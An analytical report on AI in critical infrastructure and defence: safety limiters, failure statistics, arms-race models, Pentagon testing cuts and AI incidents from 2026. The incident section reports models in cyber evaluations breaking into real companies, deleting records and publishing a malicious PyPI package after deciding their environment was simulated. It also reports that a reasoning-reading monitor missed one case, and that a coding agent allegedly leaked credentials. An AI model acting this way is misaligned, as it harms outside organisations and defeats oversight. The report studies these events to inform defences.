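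This calculation assumes that the two fail independently and that nobody is attacking the model. An attacker may be able to make almost every command dangerous, so engineers should design the limiter as if every command it receives were dangerous.

The model's ordinary error rate still matters because it determines how often the limiter must act. A model that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 1 per cent dangerously wrong will trigger the limiter ten times a day. If the limiter fails once in 1,000 times, a dangerous command will get through about every 100 days. The SIL figures in the table assume at most about one demand a year, so a limiter with a high SIL rating may be inadequate for a model that errs often.

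A simple safety system is easier to trust. The approval check that Shayoni and colleagues tested compares six facts, including the device, the change and the time. Each fact either matches the record or doesn't, so there are only 64 combinations, and an engineer could test them all. The software should allow just one. In the researchers' 100 test examples, the check correctly allowed the ten valid changes and blocked the other 90. By contrast, the absence of failures in the 240 attacks shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.58 per cent, by their slightly more cautious version of the 3/n calculation.

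Engineers can also restrict a model to a fixed list of actions. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model picks an action, then conventional software checks the details and turns it into a command, so the model can't invent its own commands. It could still choose a permitted action at the wrong moment, and the paper warns that in operational technology (OT) a bad recommendation could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

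Some proposed safety systems use another neural network as the checker, so the checker's reliability must also be shown before use. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) used data from a water-treatment test plant to simulate a tank at risk of overfilling. A language model suggested ways to drain it. Simple rules rejected any suggestion that would add water, and a forecasting model predicted the effect of the rest.

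The system carried out no physically invalid action in 15 trials, but it had to intervene in only eight of them. Eight trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent. The chosen actions kept the predicted water level below the critical limit in five of those eight. The researchers estimated the effect of draining with a simple formula and did not test it on a real tank. An engineer could easily verify the rule against adding water, but not the forecasting model.

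Many jobs have no rule this simple. Software can calculate whether a switching action would overload a power line, but it can't easily tell whether an alarm ranking or a maintenance forecast is wrong. A safety system also needs a safe state to put the equipment in. A boiler can shut down, but cutting power to a city to protect a transformer may endanger people who depend on it.

Attackers may target the safety system too. Chigullapally and colleagues cite the Triton malware, which attacked the systems that keep an industrial plant safe when its normal controls fail. An operator therefore has to keep the limiter out of reach of both the AI and the network the AI uses. If an AI agent could change the limiter's settings, a single prompt injection could defeat both the agent and the limiter, and the model would again need the 300,000 clean tests.

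## What recorded incidents show

Several AI incidents that came to light in 2026 had ordinary causes. A contractor reportedly shared a password, a test network turned out to be connected to the internet, and an intelligence database still listed a school as a military base. None of these incidents is known to have involved poisoned training data or a secret extracted from a model's weights.

These incidents are still relevant to the dispute over adoption because, in most of them, a safeguard that could have contained the mistake was missing or switched off.

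### Sensitive data sent to outside services

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. The system holds controlled unclassified information and runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified material, which connects to the internet. According to *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), the contractor gave the agent their own login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The agent then had administrator powers and ran for two months.

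During that time the agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged the site because of a flaw that could let attackers use prompt injection to make a coding agent steal credentials. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. The agent may instead have sent the data because its task seemed to require it.

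WIRED relied on unnamed sources, and Accenture rejects the allegations, which it says were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". The company did not say who investigated. It also did not make clear whether it denies that the agent was connected and sent the data, or denies only that anyone broke the rules. The Pentagon declined to comment.

If WIRED's account is right, the weakness was in access control. The agent used the contractor's identity, so its actions would have looked like an employee's. Giving the agent a separate identity, as the joint guidance recommends, would have made it easier to spot and restrict. The Pentagon currently bars its staff from using Claude, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), but a ban has little effect if nobody notices when someone uses a personal account.

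The passwords would be easy to change, but the Pentagon can't quickly rearrange its network, so the map is a bigger problem. Someone would also have to review the code the agent wrote. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, pointed out that software is often tested on NIPRNet before it moves to classified networks, where malicious code could start to behave differently. He was describing a possibility, and WIRED found no indication that hackers had reached a classified system.

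An earlier case at CISA itself is better confirmed. Politico reported in January 2026 that the agency's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Four Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* said the uploads set off security alerts and led the department to review whether federal information had been exposed.

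The department prohibited ChatGPT for most employees, but a CISA spokesperson told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala had permission to use it "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". CISA has confirmed that he used ChatGPT, but the description of the files comes from the officials. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the agency about the report. He had already written twice about a cyberattack on CISA that released information on how American infrastructure operates.

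Monitoring worked better at CISA than it reportedly did at the Pentagon, since automated alerts flagged the uploads. But an alert can't retrieve a document from another company's servers. Software that blocked each upload until someone had checked the file would have protected the documents better, even from a senior official with permission to use the tool.

### Models that attacked real companies during tests

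In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber-security tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much more critical assessment of the models' behaviour.

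In these incidents, an outside company had built exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional firm's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

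The model Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

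In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security software removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

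Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

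The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated as planned. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that a mistaken connection can't explain, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that case too.

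Most of what is known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. The company has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigate the incidents with access to its records and staff.

When Anthropic recreated the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the results are hard to apply to real systems.

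Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the original incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. This supports the engineers' preference for checks that look at what an AI system does and ignore its explanation.

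Infrastructure operators also use simulations to test AI before they give it control. If someone accidentally left a simulator connected to the real plant, an agent might treat real pumps as simulated ones. Telling the agent it has no access would not protect the pumps. The operator would have to check every connection before the trial and keep the plant's conventional safety limits active throughout.

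### Old data and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. UN and Iranian officials had earlier put it at 168 or more, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The Trump administration has not publicly accepted responsibility, but American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations.

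The accounts agree that the target information was out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a football pitch. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former American officials. It reports that some intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

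The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This account is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, and only the Pentagon's investigation is likely to explain the discrepancy. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been effectively complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

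The accounts differ over how much AI contributed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the compound would have come from a target list people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a simple web search could have found the school.

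Six months later, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for AI. They said that some staff at US Central Command, which oversaw the strike, had relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven system and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon inquiry found that both outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed.

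These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain how the wrong label got into the database, and Bloomberg's help explain why nobody caught it. In both accounts, people had classified the site as military long before the war. The public does not know how far Maven's ranking moved the school up the target list. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) points out that some details still depend on what officials have told reporters.

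The weakness was therefore mostly in the data and in how people relied on the software. This failure differed from the brittleness that the Air Force found in its target-recognition program, because Maven could have worked exactly as designed and still passed on a false entry. A more accurate language model would not have helped unless it also had access to the analysts' notes from 2019.

Speed made the error harder to catch. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If one in every 1,000 entries in a target database were dangerously out of date, a force striking ten targets a day would hit such a site about once every 100 days, and might learn from the first mistake before making a second. At the pace of this war, it would hit about one on the first day and 13 in the first month.

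Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and who might have noticed the problem, by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school, though the rules did not require them to. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

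Militaries made similar mistakes before they had AI. O'Connor cites an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up the same error if it only copies existing procedures. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

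AI could do some of that checking. After the strike, Palantir reportedly changed its software to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Supporters of adoption can fairly cite this as a use of AI that might save lives. But the feature would catch an error like the one at Minab only if it used a separate source, such as recent satellite images.

In a possible second case, the AI itself may have produced the false information. CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had wrongly led the United States to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error emerged when American forces moved to force an inspection, and one source said the incident nearly started a war. This account comes from ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), an Iranian news agency's summary of O'Connor's article,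 so it is much weaker evidence than the many interviews about Minab.

### Attackers who use AI

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens S7 controllers, which run pumps and other machinery. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers searched for controllers exposed to the internet and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies called this an active threat and said that AI had dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write such scripts.

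The hackers were still exploring and preparing, and the agencies did not say that this campaign had damaged any equipment or who was behind it. In July, the agencies had warned that hackers linked to Iran were targeting controllers from Siemens and other makers. In early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers. Greig does not say whether AI played any part in those intrusions.

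The Siemens campaign exploited known software flaws and controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, said that many operators do not know their controllers are exposed, because an outside vendor connected them. He thinks operators should plan for losing control of the equipment, including cases where staff in the control room can no longer see what the equipment is doing.

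The campaign confirms the warning that attackers already have AI, but it is weaker evidence that utilities must respond by installing their own. The agencies' first recommendations were to take controllers off the internet, install patches and monitor for attacks. A small water company could disconnect its controllers from the internet without buying anything, and this would stop outsiders from reaching them directly, whether a person or an AI had written the script.

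### What missing incidents can prove

None of these cases involved a poisoned model disrupting a power station or a water supply, an outcome that critics of rapid adoption worry about. How much this weakens their case depends on how likely the public would be to learn of such an attack.

The calculation is the same as for a run of clean tests, with hidden incidents in place of passed tests. Suppose each incident independently has a one in ten chance of becoming public. If no incidents have become public, it is unlikely, by the usual 95 per cent standard, that more than about 28 have happened. If the chance is only one in 100, nearly 300 could have happened. A lack of public reports is therefore good evidence that an attack is not common, provided that people usually notice and report it.

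The cases from 2026 suggest that organisations often don't notice such incidents. Anthropic managed to contact two of the first three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic also missed a fourth incident, from January, when it first searched about 141,000 test records. It found that incident in August because it was gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Few infrastructure operators keep records that would allow a search like that.

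A backdoor would be harder to find than a break-in, because its effect might look like an ordinary mistake. If an alarm assistant ranked a dangerous fault last, investigators would probably blame poor training data or a software bug. They would discover the sabotage only if they had the model's exact input and version and thought to look for a trigger.

People who do notice an incident may keep it quiet. Matt Triner, who runs an IT consultancy, told WIRED that contractors can fear losing work if they disclose a breach. Armed forces have their own reasons for secrecy. The findings on the Minab strike remained unpublished even though reporters, members of Congress and the UN had asked about it. There would be much less pressure to disclose an incident with no visible victims.

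Large-scale disruption is harder to hide. If a city loses power for a day, people notice, although they may not learn the cause. The lack of a known case therefore makes it unlikely that poisoned models are already causing frequent, serious blackouts. It is much weaker evidence against small failures, and almost no evidence against a backdoor that an attacker is saving for a war, because an unused backdoor causes no incident.

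Attackers have also had few opportunities, because AI that can send commands to equipment is still rare. Suppose 100 plants used AI controllers for a year and none suffered an attack through the model. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as three attacks per 100 plants a year. If 10,000 plants then installed the same kind of system, there would be 300 attacks a year at that rate. The rate could also rise, because a flaw shared by thousands of plants would be more attractive to an attacker.

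Attackers may have easier methods than poisoning training data. A hacker who can find an exposed Siemens controller has little reason to spend months planting documents in a training set and hoping that a developer collects them. This supports spending first on passwords, patches and network connections. Poisoning could appear more often in the record as utilities fix those weaknesses and give AI more control, since it would then be more useful relative to other methods.

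Operators can make a lack of incidents more informative by saving their AI systems' inputs, outputs and version numbers, and by investigating unexplained errors even when no one was hurt. If 1,000 plants did this for several years and found no sign of sabotage, that would be much stronger evidence than a lack of reports from plants that kept no records.

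## Does international competition weaken safety checks?

Investigating unexplained errors takes time and money, and a government that believes it is in a race with other countries may feel it can spare neither. Researchers have warned since at least 2013 that rivalry could push everyone to use AI before it is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West think the idea of a race with China is already weakening safety checks in the United States.

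Events in 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that international competition weakens safety checks. The Army hurriedly put insecure software on a new command system that it wanted for a war with a major power. But when the Pentagon cut its testing office and the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, officials cited costs and unfinished standards more than China.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

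*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

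A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ. A small µ means that cutting corners matters more than skill. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

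s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about capabilities. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
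| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely here, as one would expect. More surprisingly, knowledge also increases the danger, because it gives a team reason to take risks if it learns that it is weak, or to cut corners if it learns that it leads but a rival is close behind. However, a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful.

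The model shows how a race could lead to disaster, but its numbers are assumptions. It also fits infrastructure imperfectly. When e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. A country would be worse off if its own power grid failed than if it adopted AI second, so it has more reason to be careful than a team in the model.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, made a similar argument about governments in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019). By then, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programmes, and Vladimir Putin had said that the leading nation would "become the ruler of the world". Scharre thought the perception of a race was a greater danger than falling behind, because it would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems. Countries might then endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

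### How nuclear engineers set limits during an arms race

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares today's talk of an AI race with the nuclear arms race of the Cold War. It focuses on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb as part of the Manhattan Project and later worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought President Truman was right to use the bomb, but he also pioneered a way of deciding how safe a dangerous technology has to be.

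Starr thought that engineers should estimate how often a system will fail and how much harm it will do, and that society should decide how much harm to accept. In a democracy, elected representatives and regulators make that decision after public debate. Their decision sets a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act.

For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which he considered similar to the risks of everyday life. In a city of a million people, that would be 100 deaths a year. Although this limit may seem shockingly high, engineers can test a design against it. To test a design against a promise to avoid catastrophe, they would first need a definition of catastrophe and a limit on how likely it can be.

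Starr also saw that adding up the total harm can hide how it is distributed, which people care about. Many would consider one person being disabled for a year worse than 365 people each being disabled for a day, although the number of days is the same. He associated decisions based only on the total with autocracies. He also thought that autocracies and armed forces give too much weight to protecting the regime, whereas democracies also consider the risk to each person. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that a government preoccupied with beating China will make the same choice and accept deaths to deploy AI faster.

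### What Khlaaf and Myers West think replaced those limits

No government has set an equivalent threshold for AI in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have filled the gap with their own judgements, while borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering and changing its meaning. They call this "safety revisionism".

In engineering, safety means that a system doesn't cause unacceptable harm to people, the environment or important equipment. AI developers often use the word to mean alignment or a lack of dangerous abilities. A perfectly aligned assistant could still misread a diagram and recommend disconnecting the wrong power line.

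A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Regulators often require one before they approve a system. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* proposed using a safety case to help set a target for how robust a model's safeguards should be. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this order is backwards because society should set the limit first, and the safety case should then show whether the system meets it. Safety integrity levels are one way to express such a limit.

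Red-teaming has changed in a similar way. In cyber-security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. For AI developers, it usually means trying to make a model produce harmful answers, then adjusting the model. This can improve the model, but it doesn't test whether control-room staff would notice a bad command and recover from it.

Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise general tests of ability, such as puzzles. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, not for vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on puzzles is poor evidence that a model can help direct a battle. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate foundation models. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force took the general approach to testing and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric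 experimentation".

They argue that the arms-race story has made these substitutes acceptable. Vice-President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and called for building reliable power plants instead. They reply that safety engineering made power plants reliable.

Their criticism of the vocabulary is persuasive. A manager who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume that it meets a nuclear or military standard. But they don't show that developers would have used stricter methods if China had not been a rival. Some of the new methods address a different problem. A safety case for a single power station won't cover the risk that a stranger uses a model to write malware, so someone has to test what the model can do.

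The history of nuclear power also complicates their argument. If engineers could set strict limits during a nuclear arms race, competition doesn't inevitably weaken safety checks. In a comment that the AI Now Institute reproduced, Khlaaf said that the AI arms race "is now being used" to help the technology industry and avoid scrutiny. She is describing lobbying that uses the race as an excuse. If she is right, better relations with China would not restore the checks, because companies would still want to avoid them.

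### When rushing makes sense

Suppose two states are about to deploy the same kind of AI. The first to deploy gains 10 and the other gets 0, but if they tie, each gets 5. A state that rushes will beat a careful one. However, it also has to pay L, the expected cost of failures caused by its haste. If rushing adds a 30 per cent chance of a failure that costs 10, for example, L is 3. The table shows what one state ends up with:

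| Its choice | If the other state is careful | If the other state rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 5 | 0 |
| Rush | 10 − L | 5 − L |

If the other state is careful, rushing is better when 10 − L is more than 5. If the other state rushes, rushing is better when 5 − L is more than 0. Both conditions hold when L is below 5, so each state should rush whatever the other does. At L = 3, both rush and get 2 each, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful. If L is above 5, neither should rush, even if the other does.

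Whether a state should rush also depends on the size of the prize. If the winner gains V and a tie gives each state half of it, a state does better by rushing when L is less than V/2. It should therefore rush for a prize of 20 even if L is 7, but not for a prize of 4 even if L is only 3.

Much of the dispute over AI in infrastructure is about the size of the prize and of L. Hegseth's AI strategy assumes a large prize and a comparatively small L. Dunford, Townsend and Morell argue that an early lead will last, which would make the prize larger still. Khlaaf and Myers West think L is large and the prize unproven. Engineers who favour strict limits on AI want to reduce L so that a state loses less by deploying early. A water company gains almost nothing from being first in the world, so even a small L is a reason to wait.

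Neither government knows L in advance. If both think it is 3 and it is really 7, both rush and end up with −2. Testing is one of the main ways to estimate L, so a government that cuts tests to save time also loses evidence about whether rushing is worthwhile. The people who decide may not bear all of L themselves. If L is 7 but a contractor or ministry expects to bear only half of it, or 3.5, it will still want to rush.

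The two states have more reason to be careful if they face the same choice repeatedly, as they might with each new generation of models. Suppose L is 3 and each state stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. If both stay careful, each gets 5 per round. A state that rushes first gets 7 in that round and 2 in every later one. Staying careful is at least as good as rushing if there is always at least a 40 per cent chance of another round. But this works only if each state can see what the other did. It also fails if the first winner gains a permanent lead, because there is then no later round in which to punish it.

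### The Army's new command system

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) brings maps, radios, drones and planning software together on one platform and uses AI to help commanders decide faster. Anduril, a defence technology company, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Anduril said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract.

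On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote that the Army should treat Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could potentially open any data on the system, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that needed examining.

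Chiulli described an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the Army's security process had quickly identified the problems and put mitigations in place (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found any vulnerabilities in its platform.

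The Army had tightened its checks by the following summer. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it. During the desert exercise that reporters saw, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

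Rivalry clearly influenced the programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, says the system is meant for large-scale combat against countries with similar military power. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) adds that the Pentagon made speed of delivery the organising principle of its purchasing in November 2025. That was two months after Chiulli's memo, so the new policy could not have caused the flaws he found. But the Army's leaders still stress speed. When Army Secretary Dan Driscoll announced that the system was ready for wider use, he said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026).

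Even so, the Army did not need to leave out activity logs to keep up with China. It added stricter checks within a year and still declared the system ready on 29 July 2026. Ordinary haste explains the missing controls better than a need to choose between speed and security. The episode also suggests that at least one check worked, because an Army official found the flaws while the system was a prototype.

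The Army may still be moving too fast in other ways. It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032, but GAO found that it had no detailed schedule or estimate of the total cost. In tests early in 2026, the communications equipment worked well, but the Army did not run it at full capacity. A review of how the system would withstand new threats was still to come.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

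In 1983, Congress created an independent office to oversee weapons testing, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons, with or without AI, work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts reduced the office's ability to oversee tests. Some staff had to take on more programmes or work in fields they did not know. They told auditors that this made soldiers more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped.

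GAO counted 89 civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The team that assesses cyber-security fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine. The number of programmes the office oversees dropped from 265 to 173. Each civilian post therefore covered about three programmes before the cuts, nearly six just after them and nearly four by January. The workload per post had fallen most of the way back by then, but partly because the office was overseeing 92 fewer programmes.

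Hegseth's stated reasons for the cuts had little directly to do with China. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he presented the decision as a way to save $300 million a year.

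Members of Congress have challenged this explanation. In an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they said the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts and had taken the office's annual reports off its website. The Pentagon had told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was involved in the internal review. The members also asked whether defence companies had helped choose which programmes to remove from oversight, though the question alone is not evidence of lobbying.

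Cost-cutting and impatience with procedure therefore explain the cuts to the testing office better than foreign competition does. A government worried about China's weapons would have good reason to test its own. But competition may have made the cuts easier to defend, since Hegseth could present a smaller office as a way to get weapons to soldiers sooner.

The cuts could make it easier to avoid tests altogether. The armed forces can use a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and equipment that needs little development. Staff at the testing office told GAO they feared the armed forces would use this route to avoid some tests. According to the letter from Congress, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects using this route in February 2026.

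### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk AI, including some systems used in critical infrastructure. These duties were to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Operators therefore have another 16 months to install such systems before the duties apply.

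The official explanation is mostly administrative. The amendment's text, published by the Council of the EU, attributes the change to delays in preparing the technical standards that would set out how companies can comply. When the European Commission proposed the change, it also said that governments had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies that would enforce the rules. It warned that starting without them could greatly increase companies' costs.

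These are good reasons for some delay. Without agreed standards, a grid company might pay for one kind of test and later learn that regulators wanted another. But the EU could have kept the basic duties, such as human oversight, and postponed only those that depended on missing standards. That would have protected the public better than a blanket delay, though it would have been more complicated for companies.

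Competitiveness may also have played a part. The amendment is part of a wider campaign to simplify European law, and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten packages on subjects from farming to cars and chemicals. A general desire to help European business could explain both the amendment and the changes to farm rules, which an AI race can't explain. Companies facing compliance costs had an interest in a delay, but the official documents do not show how much their lobbying mattered.

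In the meantime, European operators must follow existing laws on cyber-security, infrastructure resilience, energy and technical safety, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. A power company, for example, must still protect its network, but legal requirements written specifically for AI will come later.

### Cooperation during the rivalry

Governments also issued new safety advice in this period. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helped issue the joint guidance on operational technology five weeks before Hegseth's memorandum. The Pentagon's own specialists were still urging caution despite the rivalry with China, although their advice, unlike Hegseth's orders, was voluntary.

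The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI risks. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Weeks earlier, Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, to keep the country's lead over China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

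Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel might help if one country mistook the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

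The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

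Rivals can therefore compete over chips and still agree that some uses of AI are too dangerous. But published accounts of the summits mention no inspections or penalties, either of which might make rushing less attractive. In the two-state example with L = 3, a penalty of more than 2 would make both states careful. The talks might also help if the two governments shared details of AI failures, because both could then estimate L more accurately.

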